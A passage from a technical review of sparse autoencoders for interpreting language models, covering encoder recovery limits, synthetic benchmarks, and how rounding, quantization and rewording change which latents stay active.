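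A ReLU encoder whose rows equal the atoms doesn't recover the true code. Each pair of atoms has a cosine of −1/2, so the code (1, 1, 0) gives pre-activations of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The support is right, but the coefficients are half what they should be. The code (3, 1, 0) gives 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so the encoder misses the second atom. Doubling the encoder rows corrects the first code, but then the code (1, 0, 0) comes out as (2, 0, 0). *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls errors of this kind "feature shrinking" and "feature vanishing". It proves that when the overlapping atoms form regular polygons, as these three do, setting the encoder rows equal to the atoms minimises the SAE's loss.

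O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that no other choice of rows solves the problem. Suppose there are more atoms than coordinates (m > n), k is at least 2, and a ReLU encoder returns every code with up to k active atoms exactly. Entry (i, j) of the m × m matrix WD is the score that atom j contributes to latent i. The proof, here for non-negative codes and an encoder without offsets, has three steps:

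1. If only atom i is active, latent i must return its coefficient and every other latent must stay off. The diagonal entries of WD are therefore 1, and the others are zero or negative.
2. If atoms i and j are both active, latent i must still return exactly its own coefficient. Atom j therefore can't contribute anything to it, and every off-diagonal entry is zero.
3. WD is then the identity matrix. As with exact round trips through a TopK encoder, this requires linearly independent atoms, which is impossible when m > n.

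Offsets don't help, because latent i can return several different coefficients exactly only if its offset is zero. O'Neill and colleagues use the term *amortisation gap* for the shortfall between a fixed encoder's codes and the best sparse codes. The encoder is "amortised" because the computation for inference is done once, during training, instead of again for every activation. The theorem doesn't cover encoders that have more layers or refine their estimate over several steps, like those in the identifiable SAEs of Nelson and colleagues.

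Finding only the support is easier than recovering exact coefficients, which the theorem is about. In the three-atom example, the encoder finds both active atoms whenever the larger coefficient is less than twice the smaller. But if the ratio between coefficients has no limit, no one-step encoder finds every support. Any non-zero off-diagonal entry of WD, multiplied by a large enough coefficient, either hides a small active coefficient or switches on a false latent. The off-diagonal entries would again all have to be zero, which is impossible when m > n.

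### Why the same encoder can succeed on typical codes

Earlier theorems seem to contradict this one. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) proves that a one-step autoencoder approximately recovers the true code if the rows of its weight matrix have length 1 and low coherence and its offsets are close to minus the data mean. Recovery is more accurate for sparser codes. O'Neill and colleagues also discuss results by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and by Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019). These results assume random codes and, in some cases, an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary.

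The positive theorems are compatible with the negative one because they allow small errors in the coefficients and a small share of failed codes, whereas a single imperfect code is enough to confirm the negative theorem.

A random dictionary with 4,096 atoms in 768 coordinates illustrates the difference between the two standards. Suppose the encoder rows equal the atoms and every active coefficient is 1. With 10 active atoms, interference adds an error to each score with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 then gives exactly the right support for about 98% of activations, even though almost no coefficient is exactly right. With 40 active atoms, the standard deviation rises to 0.23, and even with a well-chosen threshold of about 0.7, the encoder typically misses about four of the 40 atoms and adds about four false ones. The lasso's recovery limit for random dictionaries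 of this size is 43 active atoms, so it can still find the right support when 40 are active.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use more realistic synthetic data, with 16,384 atoms in 768 coordinates and about 34 atoms active at a time. Some atoms tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general "parent" atom is active. For each of the 4,096 most frequent atoms, they train a logistic regression on the true labels. These classifiers are also linear maps followed by a threshold, and they reach an average F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A one-step encoder can therefore detect most of these atoms, but SAE training doesn't produce that encoder.

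The benchmark favours one-step encoders by giving every atom an average coefficient between 4 and 5. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the coefficients more variable, F1 falls for every type of SAE, because interference hides the weak coefficients. We would expect this from the guarantee for thresholding in the previous section.

### How large the gap is in small experiments

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap with 16 atoms, 8 coordinates and 3 active atoms. They varied how much the methods knew in advance:

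- *The true codes are known.* They trained encoders directly to predict z*. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units reached a code correlation about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms, 200 coordinates, 20 active atoms and 500,000 training examples.
- *The true dictionary is known.* The encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-step encoder. Optimising the code separately for each activation did best, with a correlation of about 0.75.
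- *Neither is known.* Sparse coding, which optimises each code and learns the dictionary from the results, beat the SAE by more than 10%. Optimising the codes on the SAE's own dictionary, however, gave about the same correlation as the SAE's encoder.

The first experiment is the cleanest test of the theorem because it involves no dictionary learning. The last experiment suggests that the encoder is not the only problem.

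Two features of the data probably lower all of these scores. First, the data have only 8 coordinates, and later experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the lasso starts to work at around 2k log(m/k), which is 10 for these sizes. Second, the non-zero coefficients follow a normal distribution, so half are negative, and a ReLU can't return negative values. A latent that was perfect for positive coefficients and zero for negative ones would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true coefficient. This limit applies equally to one-step and deeper encoders that end in a ReLU, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

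In the tests without a known dictionary, the correlations fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 when some atoms were much more common than others. Sparse coding still did best, but by a smaller margin.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o write an explanation of each latent and tested whether the explanation predicted where the latent was active. The median F1 was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE and sparse coding. They attribute sparse coding's low score to a poorly tuned implementation. The result suggests that a more powerful encoder doesn't have to produce less interpretable latents, but Korznikov and colleagues' near-random SAEs show that a high interpretability score doesn't mean the atoms are right.

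### Better inference on the SAE's own dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their experiments to find out whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault. They draw a random dictionary, activate up to k atoms with coefficients between 0 and 1, and add no noise. To solve the lasso for each activation, they use FISTA, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error and then shrinks them towards zero. They compare:

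- FISTA with the true dictionary, as an upper limit;
- DL-FISTA, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating a learned dictionary;
- several types of SAE;
- FISTA with a trained SAE's dictionary, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code.

The first experiment varies the number of coordinates, for dictionaries of 50 to 200 atoms with 3 to 10 active. When FISTA is given the true dictionary, its recovery jumps from poor to near-perfect at about 2k log(m/k) coordinates, or 46 for 100 atoms with 10 active. DL-FISTA makes the same jump at a somewhat higher number of coordinates. The SAEs improve with more coordinates, but their code correlation levels off between 0.2 and 0.5, even where FISTA recovers nearly everything.

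More data doesn't help the SAEs either. With 100 atoms, 47 coordinates and 10 active atoms, DL-FISTA improves from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs stay at around 0.35 to 0.45 with up to 100,000, and JumpReLU SAEs fall below 0.1.

Running FISTA on the SAE's dictionary barely changes the codes, so the encoder is not the only fault. The SAE's encoder and both versions of FISTA on its dictionary have correlations between about 0.15 and 0.4, whereas DL-FISTA reaches 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. The choice of λ doesn't explain the gap. With 5,000 atoms, the best λ raises the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, but FISTA with the true dictionary reaches about 0.95. Most SAE atoms point in the wrong directions, and rescaling them makes no difference.

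The results for TopK are less clear. In the dictionary tests with 100 atoms, the TopK SAE has an average atom cosine of 0.93 and a code correlation of about 0.87, even on combinations of atoms absent from its training data. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.35 to 0.45 in the data-size experiment, which also uses 100 atoms with 10 active. The evidence that SAEs learn wrong directions is therefore much stronger for ReLU and JumpReLU than for TopK.

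DL-FISTA's correlation falls to about 0.3 with 10,000 atoms, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues take as evidence that dictionary learning is hard at scale. The fall may also reflect a lack of data, because they train on only 5,000 activations with 10 active atoms each, so an average atom appears about five times. With 5,000 atoms, the TopK SAE selects the right number of latents, but its precision is only 0.03. The learned atoms have cosines of 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones at this size, so we can't tell from the low precision how much of the error comes from the encoder.

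A different experiment does show a fault in the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues train on three atoms in two dimensions and withhold one of the three possible pairs. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder makes recovery nearly perfect for the pairs used in training. For the withheld pair, the encoder still returns supports from the training data. FISTA, if its dictionary is right, does not depend on which pairs appeared in training.

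### When the encoder matters, and when the dictionary does

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with far more data, using a million activations, each with 768 coordinates and about 60 active atoms. They trained SAEs of the correct width, then fixed the dictionaries and solved for each code with FISTA. All atoms were equally common in these runs.

| SAE | Atoms | Atom cosine | Code correlation, SAE encoder | Code correlation, FISTA |
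|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

This pattern reconciles the two earlier papers. When the dictionary is nearly right, most of the remaining error comes from the encoder and better inference removes it, but better inference does not help when the dictionary is wrong. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) finds a similar contrast using the lasso. Its supervised version recovers the true codes almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested, whereas unsupervised dictionary learning reaches a code correlation of about 0.86 with one active atom and does worse with more active atoms.

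Which type of SAE learns a good dictionary depends heavily on the data. In the table, TopK does worse than ReLU as the dictionary grows. But Korznikov and colleagues find that TopK recovers far more atoms than BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct x on their own). Their data have 3,200 atoms in 100 coordinates, with about 20 active. When all atoms are equally common, TopK recovers 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK finds only three atoms. With realistic, very unequal frequencies, TopK recovers 43% and the others 7–9%, although all four explain about 71% of the variance. Almost all the atoms they find are among the most common.

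Swapping the encoder after training also can't explain why the dictionary is wrong. During training, the encoder's codes determine which atoms each update changes, so a poor encoder can produce a poor dictionary. Choi and colleagues test this by solving for each code with FISTA throughout training. Their method recovers both atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including the 12,288-atom case and very unequal frequencies. This shows that large dictionaries can be learned from a million activations.

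This is good evidence against the one-step encoder, but the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the method also refits the selected coefficients without the lasso penalty and discourages similar atoms from being active together. In a test on the language model Pythia-160M, sparse coding without these two additions left 9,767 of 12,288 atoms permanently inactive.

Better inference during training can make the atoms worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test SAEs that use matching pursuit, which selects atoms one at a time like OMP but doesn't refit earlier coefficients. These SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 true atoms. They reconstruct the activations better than any other type tested, but their atoms and supports are among the worst. Reducing the number of coordinates in the activations makes the true atoms overlap more, and these SAEs then reconstruct the activations better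 but recover the atoms less well. A flexible encoder can evidently use accidental overlaps between atoms to reduce the error without finding the true atoms.

The training objective may also be part of the problem. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows in a simplified model that sparse reconstruction can reward merging several features into one latent or splitting one feature across several, even with unlimited data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that an SAE learns incorrect features if its sparsity level (L0) is wrong.

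### A penalty for codes that change on a second pass

Even perfect reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the right codes, according to *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at a workshop in April 2026. The paper gives upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes. The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and the sparsity of the codes, as the classical guarantees do. The lower bound comes from instability when codes pass through the decoder and encoder, and it motivates a "latent self-consistency" penalty that can be added to existing SAEs. The penalty improves recovery of the codes in tests on synthetic and real data.

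If a penalty of this kind compares a code z with the code that the encoder gives for Dz, it would detect some errors in the three-atom example and miss others. For the true code (1, 1, 0), the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). Decoding and encoding again gives (0.25, 0.25, 0), and each further pass halves the coefficients, so the penalty would detect this error. For the true code (3, 1, 0), the encoder returns (2.5, 0, 0), which lacks the second atom. Decoding and encoding again leaves this code unchanged, so only the reconstruction error shows the mistake.

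### Where synthetic data stops being informative

Synthetic activations are sparse sums of fixed directions because researchers build them that way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this makes their benchmark easier than a real model, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real one. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on settings that nobody knows for real models, such as the number of features, how often each occurs and how strongly they overlap. Changing these settings can turn near-perfect recovery into almost none, as in the TopK results. Many tests also draw the atoms at random, which avoids the near-duplicates found in trained dictionaries, though *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deliberately varies the coherence.

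Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence about real networks, because a real network may not represent every concept as a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla et al., 2026) studies concepts that occupy curved surfaces, or *manifolds*, in activation space. It finds that this structure is rarely visible in individual latents and suggests looking for groups of atoms instead. For example, if a network represents the day of the year as a position on a circle, an SAE could cover the circle with 12 atoms or with 50, and different atoms would become active in turn as the day changed. Neither dictionary would be the true one, so a change of support wouldn't necessarily be an error.

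On real activations, researchers can only compare the results of using different codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues train classifiers on codes from Gemma-2-2B for eight text-classification tasks. Average accuracy is 95.8% with DL-FISTA, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. The order matches their synthetic results, but the differences are small, and a classifier can be accurate even if the code doesn't contain the atoms that the network uses.

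## Rounding and noise: a fixed autoencoder compared with a retrained one

We have no true code to compare against for real activations, but we can shift the activations by a known amount and see what changes. Rounding is a practical case to test, because researchers often save millions of activations to disk before training an SAE. Each one takes up several kilobytes, so storing the numbers at lower precision would save space. Yeung measures the effect of this rounding by giving the rounded activations to an SAE trained on the originals, and by training a new SAE on the rounded activations. The two tests give very different results.

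### The same rounded data, two answers

Yeung saved activations for 20 million tokens from layer 6 of GPT-2 small at 32-bit precision, and trained TopK SAEs on them with 12,288 latents and k = 32. Rounding the activations to 16 bits moves them by about 0.02% of their length, and a fixed SAE's codes hardly change. On 500,000 test tokens, the correlation between a latent's coefficients before and after rounding averages 0.99997 across latents, and is above 0.9 for every latent.

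Only 60.6% of the original latents have a match with correlation r above 0.9 in an SAE trained on the rounded data, even with the same seed and the same tokens in the same order. Both tests cover the 4,860 latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens.

Retraining with the same seed on identical data reproduces the SAE exactly and keeps 100%, so the drop to 60.6% does not come from hardware randomness. A new seed keeps 23.0%, or 23.3% if it changes the initial weights but not the data order. Chance matches among the 12,288 candidates add at most 0.06 percentage points.

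| Change | Size relative to the activations | Mean r, fixed SAE | Latents kept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Smallest possible step in one value per million | 0.0000000000016 | 1.00000 | 70.5% |
| Random noise | 0.0000001 | 1.00000 | 66.0% |
| Random noise | 0.0001 | 0.99999 | 60.6% |
| 16-bit rounding | 0.0002 | 0.99997 | 60.6% |
| Random noise | 0.01 | 0.9986 | 51.2% |
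| 4-bit rounding, coordinates first standardised and rotated | 0.10 | 0.985 | 37.7% |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | 0.46 | 0.840 | 15.6% |
| New seed, same activations | 0 | – | 23.0% |

In the second row, about 15,000 of the 15 billion stored numbers change, each by the smallest step that 32-bit precision allows. This change is 100 million times smaller than 16-bit rounding, yet it causes three quarters as much loss. Increasing random noise a thousandfold, from 0.0000001 to 0.0001, adds only another 5.4 points of loss. The size of the change matters much more at the bottom of the table.

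Plain 4-bit rounding does more damage than retraining the autoencoder with a new seed because it uses one scale for all the coordinates of an activation. A few coordinates are much larger than the rest, so the scale that covers them leaves few levels for the others. Standardising each coordinate first fixes this without using more storage, and adding a rotation makes no detectable difference.

Reconstruction error doesn't reveal these losses. The unexplained variance is 13.6% for the original SAE, for 16-bit rounding and for the better 4-bit format.

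The fixed SAE's correlation ranks the storage formats in nearly the same order as retraining does, but it doesn't predict how many latents survive. With 8-bit rounding of standardised and rotated coordinates, the correlation is 0.9992 on GPT-2 small and at two layers of Pythia-1.4B, but retraining keeps 54% of latents on GPT-2 small and 43% and 38% at the two Pythia layers. JumpReLU SAEs keep 26.4% of latents after 16-bit rounding and about 24% after a new seed, so the clear difference between rounding and reseeding in TopK SAEs doesn't extend to them.

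### Why tiny changes matter in training

To find out when such small differences take effect, Yeung repeated the training run, changing a single batch each time by a relative amount of 0.0000001. When the change came at the first step, the final SAE kept 64.7% of the latents, about the same as when every batch was changed. It kept 99.9% when the change came at step 4,000 of 8,000, and all of them from step 6,000 onwards. Small differences need time to grow, and in this run the early steps largely determined which latents the SAE learned. The experiment used only one seed. The first batch also sets the decoder's initial offset, which may explain part of the effect of changing it.

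In another of Yeung's results, changing just one of the 15 billion values keeps 99.98% of latents, but this may also reflect timing rather than the number of values changed. The altered value entered training at steps 112 and 4,970. Its first appearance affected the weights only briefly, so the lasting change probably came from the second, which was too late to have much effect. Changing 77 values keeps 69.9% of latents, about the same as changing 15,000.

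TopK selection may amplify these differences. If a tiny change alters which of two latents is selected on one token, the training update goes to a different atom, and the two runs then differ by far more than the original change. The experiments don't test this conjecture.

Longer training makes different seeds agree more. The share of latents that reappear after retraining with a new seed rises from 23.0% to 33.3% with three times as much training, and to 42.3% with ten times as much. Training three times as long on fresh text gives 33.4%, so repeating the same text doesn't explain the rise. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap between seeds increases with training time.

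By contrast, agreement after 16-bit rounding falls from 60.6% to 49.2%, then rises slightly to 50.6%, so the gap between rounding and reseeding shrinks from 38 percentage points to 8. Yeung's longest runs use 328 million training tokens, counting repeats, while the Gemma Scope SAEs each trained on 4 to 16 billion, so we can't apply these percentages to them.

### What happens to the latents that don't match

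Most of the latents that fail the r > 0.9 test have changed rather than disappeared. For the change to one value in a million, lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises the share of latents kept from 70.5% to 89.8%. The lower threshold is also much easier to pass after reseeding, where the share kept rises from 23.0% to 59.4%. At r = 0.7, each latent explains only about half of the other's variance, so the same label may not fit both.

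Yeung also tests whether matched latents have the same effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions. For each of 300 latents, Yeung removes its contribution from GPT-2's activations, does the same for its best match in the retrained SAE, and compares how the predictions change. The changes nearly match (cosine above 0.9) for 68.0% of latents after 16-bit rounding and for about 23% after a new seed. These shares are close to the ones from correlation, although the two tests sometimes give different results for individual latents. Combining four new latents recovers only 12–15% of the missing ones, whether the cause was a tiny change, rounding or a new seed.

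Rounding mostly affects latents that also change with a new seed. Of the 774 latents that reappear with each of two other seeds, 95.7% survive 16-bit rounding, compared with 54.0% of the others.

A latent whose atom closely resembles another is, if anything, slightly more likely to reappear with a new seed, although the coherence guarantees suggest that such latents should be the unstable ones. The best single predictor of whether a latent reappears is how far its pre-activation exceeds the largest unselected one, relative to the size of the activation. This gap is closely related to how strongly the latent is active on average, so we can't tell which of the two matters.

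### What the margins predict for a fixed SAE

In a TopK code, the expected number of flips is proportional to the size of the noise when the noise is small, and each flip changes a coefficient by the full cutoff value. Flips therefore add squared error in proportion to the noise, while latents that stay active add squared error in proportion to its square. For small errors, 1 − r is proportional to the squared error. If flips cause most of that error, a tenfold increase in noise should increase 1 − r tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

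Yeung's measurements match this prediction closely. For random noise of relative size 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, 1 − r is 0.000015, 0.00015 and 0.0014, respectively. For the better 4-bit format, whose relative error is 0.10, 1 − r is 0.015.

Yeung also predicts each latent's value of 1 − r from the TopK margins on the original activations and the average size and direction of the rounding error. Across 11 storage formats whose errors resemble noise, the median correlation between the predicted and measured rankings is 0.98. Among simple statistics such as a latent's average or peak activation, the best reaches 0.83.

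Correlation can be high even when many latents flip on individual tokens. Suppose flips cause all the error and an active latent's root-mean-square coefficient is twice the cutoff. At correlation r, there are then about 8(1 − r) flips per active latent. With 32 active latents, 16-bit rounding would swap one active latent for another on about one token in 250, and noise of relative size 0.01 would do so on about one token in five. The better 4-bit format would cause about two swaps on a typical token, for an IoU of 0.88, even though the mean correlation is 0.985 and practically every latent's correlation is above 0.9. If coefficients are typically larger relative to the cutoff, the same correlation corresponds to more swaps.

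Ordinary computation can produce shifts of this size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) runs a Gemma model on the same text at 16-bit precision with different batch sizes. The activations move by a median of 0.49% of their length, about 24 times as much as 16-bit rounding moved Yeung's data. If an SAE for that model responded like the one for GPT-2 small, about one token in ten would have a swap even though the text and the model were the same.

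### Counting the active set under controlled noise

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the overlap between active sets directly. They train SAEs on the activations of a one-layer language model, adding Gaussian noise to the pre-activations rather than to the activation itself. The SAEs have 2,048 latents, about 256 of them active. Baker and Li encode each token twice with independent noise and compute the IoU of the two active sets, which would be about 0.07 if the sets were unrelated.

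| Standard deviation of the noise | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

Even at the lowest noise level, two passes through the TopK SAE share fewer than half of their active latents. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the median gap between the smallest selected pre-activation and the largest unselected one is only 0.0001. If neighbouring gaps are similar, several hundred latents lie within 0.05 of the cutoff on either side, and noise of that size can easily reorder them. The SAE selects one latent in eight, compared with one in 384 for the SAE on GPT-2 small, so its cutoff probably falls where pre-activations are closer together.

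The JumpReLU results are much more stable, but each row uses newly trained SAEs, which can adapt their pre-activations and thresholds to the noise. The results therefore don't show how one fixed encoder responds to increasing noise. This adaptation may be why the JumpReLU IoU stays near 0.71 as the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.05 to 0.17. At the highest noise level, the JumpReLU SAE has only 122 active latents, so its IoU isn't directly comparable with the others.

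### Rounding the model's weights

Duan's *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) keeps the SAE fixed and rounds the language model's weights, as companies do to make models cheaper to run. Duan passes the same text through the original and rounded models and computes the correlation r between each latent's coefficients in the two. A latent "survives" if r is above 0.9, is "degraded" if r is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is "damaged" if r is below 0.5. For Gemma-2-2B, Duan uses a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 12.

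Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The table gives its change on text split into separate blocks.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Mean r | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 0.966 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 0.943 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 0.891 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 0.764 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
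| 4 | +46.1% | 0.494 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

With 7-bit weights, perplexity improves while 18.7% of the active latents degrade. When the model can use preceding text from a sliding window, perplexity also improves by 3.5% at 6 bits. The improvement at 7 bits appears in five separate samples of text, but it is weak evidence that the rounded model is generally better. The original model's perplexity is 459 with separate blocks and 46 with the sliding window, so perplexity depends heavily on how much context the model gets.

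The 51.3% survival rate at 6 bits also depends on the threshold. The median correlation is 0.903, so about half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.9 even if nearly all of them had changed by a similar, moderate amount. In the smaller Pythia-70M, 62.4% of latents survive 6-bit rounding at a threshold of 0.9, and 80.1% at 0.8.

Weakly active latents are the most vulnerable. On Gemma at 6 bits, only 5% of latents survive in the quarter with the lowest peak activation, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Duan also removes the model's smallest weights until perplexity is about as high as with 6-bit rounding. Ranking latents by how much their correlation falls gives almost the same order for both methods (rank correlation 0.98). This suggests that vulnerability depends more on the latent than on the compression method, as we would expect if weak latents are close to their thresholds.

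### Comparing the studies by size of shift

Duan reports how far rounding moved the weights, but not how far it moved the activations. At 7 bits, the rounded and original weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997, which corresponds to a relative error of about 2.4%. At 6 bits, the similarity is 0.9990 and the relative error is about 4.5%.

*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) measures both weight error and activation error in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The paper's 4-bit format gives the weights a relative error of about 9.5% and moves the last layer's activations by 15–25% of their length, depending on the text. The activation error is therefore 1.6 to 2.6 times the weight error. If the same ratio held for Gemma, its activations would move by 4–6% at 7 bits and 7–12% at 6 bits. This is a rough estimate, because the model, the number format and the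 layer all differ.

By this estimate, 6-bit weights shift Gemma's activations about as much as the better 4-bit format shifts GPT-2 small's. But the mean correlation is 0.891 for Gemma and 0.985 for GPT-2 small. For a shift of the same size, the gap from perfect correlation (1 − r) is roughly six to eleven times larger for Gemma.

The growth of the error still fits the margin theory, except at layer 4 of Pythia-70M. Each bit removed roughly doubles the error in the weights. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which jumps as TopK does, so 1 − r should also roughly double per bit, and on Gemma it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. The Pythia-70M SAEs use ReLU, which has no jump, so 1 − r should grow with the square of the weight error, or about fourfold per bit. It does so at layer 2, but at layer 4 it grows only by a factor of 1.9 to 2.6. Survival at 6 bits is also much lower at layer 4 (62.4%) than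 at layer 2 (99.95%), although the weights have the same rounding error.

The direction of the shift may explain part of the difference between Gemma and GPT-2 small. Yeung's noise and the errors of the better 4-bit format have no preferred direction, whereas errors in the weights pass through several layers and may end up along directions that the network uses. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) finds that direction matters in classical sparse codes of images. For very small changes of equal size, the codes change most when the image warps, less when it moves towards another image, and least under Gaussian noise. Tests with random noise may therefore underestimate the effect of structured shifts.

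Rounding the weights also changes the network itself, so if a latent responds differently afterwards, the SAE may be reflecting a real change in what the model computes. Chen and colleagues find that such changes can have little effect on the model's output. Their 4-bit rounding lowers average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 percentage points. The error mostly rotates the final activation, by about 12.5°, but the activation's angle to a typical token's output direction changes by only 0.16°, because few of the many possible directions of rotation affect any one token's score. Random errors should likewise change a latent's pre-activation only slightly, but a JumpReLU or TopK code can still change abruptly, whereas the token probabilities change smoothly with the scores.

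## Rewording the input and counting which latents change

Rounding shifts an activation by a known amount without changing the text. When we reword the text, the network computes a new activation x′, and we control neither the size nor the direction of the shift from x. A latent can be lost because a small shift pushed its score below a threshold or because the network now represents the text differently. Counting lost latents doesn't distinguish these cases, so we also need to know how far each latent's score fell, and why.

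### Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik and colleagues put a noun into the sentence "This is a …", add up to five adjectives in front of it, and record which latents are active on the noun after each addition. They do this for 200 noun phrases, with adjectives for properties like colour, size and condition. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the SAEs have between 16,000 and 262,000 latents.

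If features add up, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate the latents for "yellow" and leave those for "shovel" active. SAEs can behave this way. Bolik and colleagues trained small ReLU SAEs on synthetic activations and compared the latents active when two features were present together with those active on either feature alone. The intersection over union (IoU) was mostly between 0.8 and 1. But the synthetic features were nearly perpendicular, so they barely interfered with each other.

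On real text, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents typically disappear. The loss grows by roughly 20 percentage points over the five adjectives and is usually larger in later layers, where a single adjective removes about half of the latents. The first adjective usually causes the largest loss. Without it, the noun directly follows "a", so a latent for nouns right after an article should switch off when an adjective is added. This raises the lost-latent rate even though nothing about the shovel has changed.

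Many of the lost latents were active earlier in the network. Bolik and colleagues check this by applying the SAE from the layer where the loss occurs to the activations of all earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, with a 16,000-latent SAE, about 60% of the latents lost in middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. In Llama 3.1 8B the share is about 40% at every depth. This suggests that the network often represents a property at the noun and then changes that representation. The evidence would be stronger with the same figure for latents that were inactive on both phrases, since some of those may also have been active earlier. An SAE trained on one layer also may not represent the activations of another accurately.

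Bolik and colleagues then examine the pre-activations of the previously active latents at the noun. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% lie between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's JumpReLU threshold, and only a few are below −θ. They conclude that the network has mostly stopped producing these latents' directions at the noun, rather than producing the opposite directions.

A latent is "near zero" in this sense whether its score slipped from 1.05θ to 0.95θ or fell from 10θ to 0, so the term doesn't imply that the latent only just missed its threshold.

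Two models don't follow the pattern, probably because their SAEs have different encoders. In Mistral 7B, nearly all the lost latents that were previously active count as negative. Its SAEs use ReLU, so an inactive latent never has a positive pre-activation, and for SAEs without learned thresholds Bolik and colleagues count anything below −0.1 as negative. In GPT-2 small, most of these latents are neither near zero nor negative. Its SAEs use TopK, so a latent can have a clearly positive pre-activation and still drop out because other latents have higher ones.

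### How far above the threshold the lost latents were

Every lost latent has fallen below a threshold or cutoff, whatever the cause, so it is useful to know how far above it the latent was before. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measure this margin using paraphrases. They had GPT-4o write the paraphrases and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged.

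The table shows results for 148 pairs of texts, using a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The gap is a latent's pre-activation minus its threshold.

| Gap on the original text | Active latents | Share that drop out | Mean gap, original | Mean gap, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 918 | 61.8% | 0.10 | −0.34 |
| 0.2 to 0.55 | 1,376 | 48.5% | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| 0.55 to 1.4 | 2,292 | 28.6% | 0.94 | 0.54 |
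| 1.4 to 3.1 | 2,294 | 11.3% | 2.13 | 1.68 |
| 3.1 to 7.6 | 1,376 | 3.8% | 4.70 | 3.95 |
| above 7.6 | 918 | 1.5% | 16.46 | 15.50 |

Overall, about 24% of the active latents drop out. Half of the active latents have a gap below 1.4, and they account for 85% of those that drop out.

Huang and colleagues find the same pattern in a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small with 12,288 latents and k = 128. Of the eighth of latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% drop out, compared with 0.6% of the eighth furthest from it. The first figure may be too high, because the groups seem to include selected latents with scores of zero or less, which the ReLU switches off anyway. The test also encodes the average activation across a text's tokens, although the SAE was trained on single tokens.

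The gap therefore predicts well which latents will drop out, but it doesn't explain why their scores change. Huang and colleagues write the new gap as the old gap plus a change η, so a latent drops out when η is negative and larger in size than the old gap. This is true by definition, whether η is random jitter or the result of the network dropping a concept.

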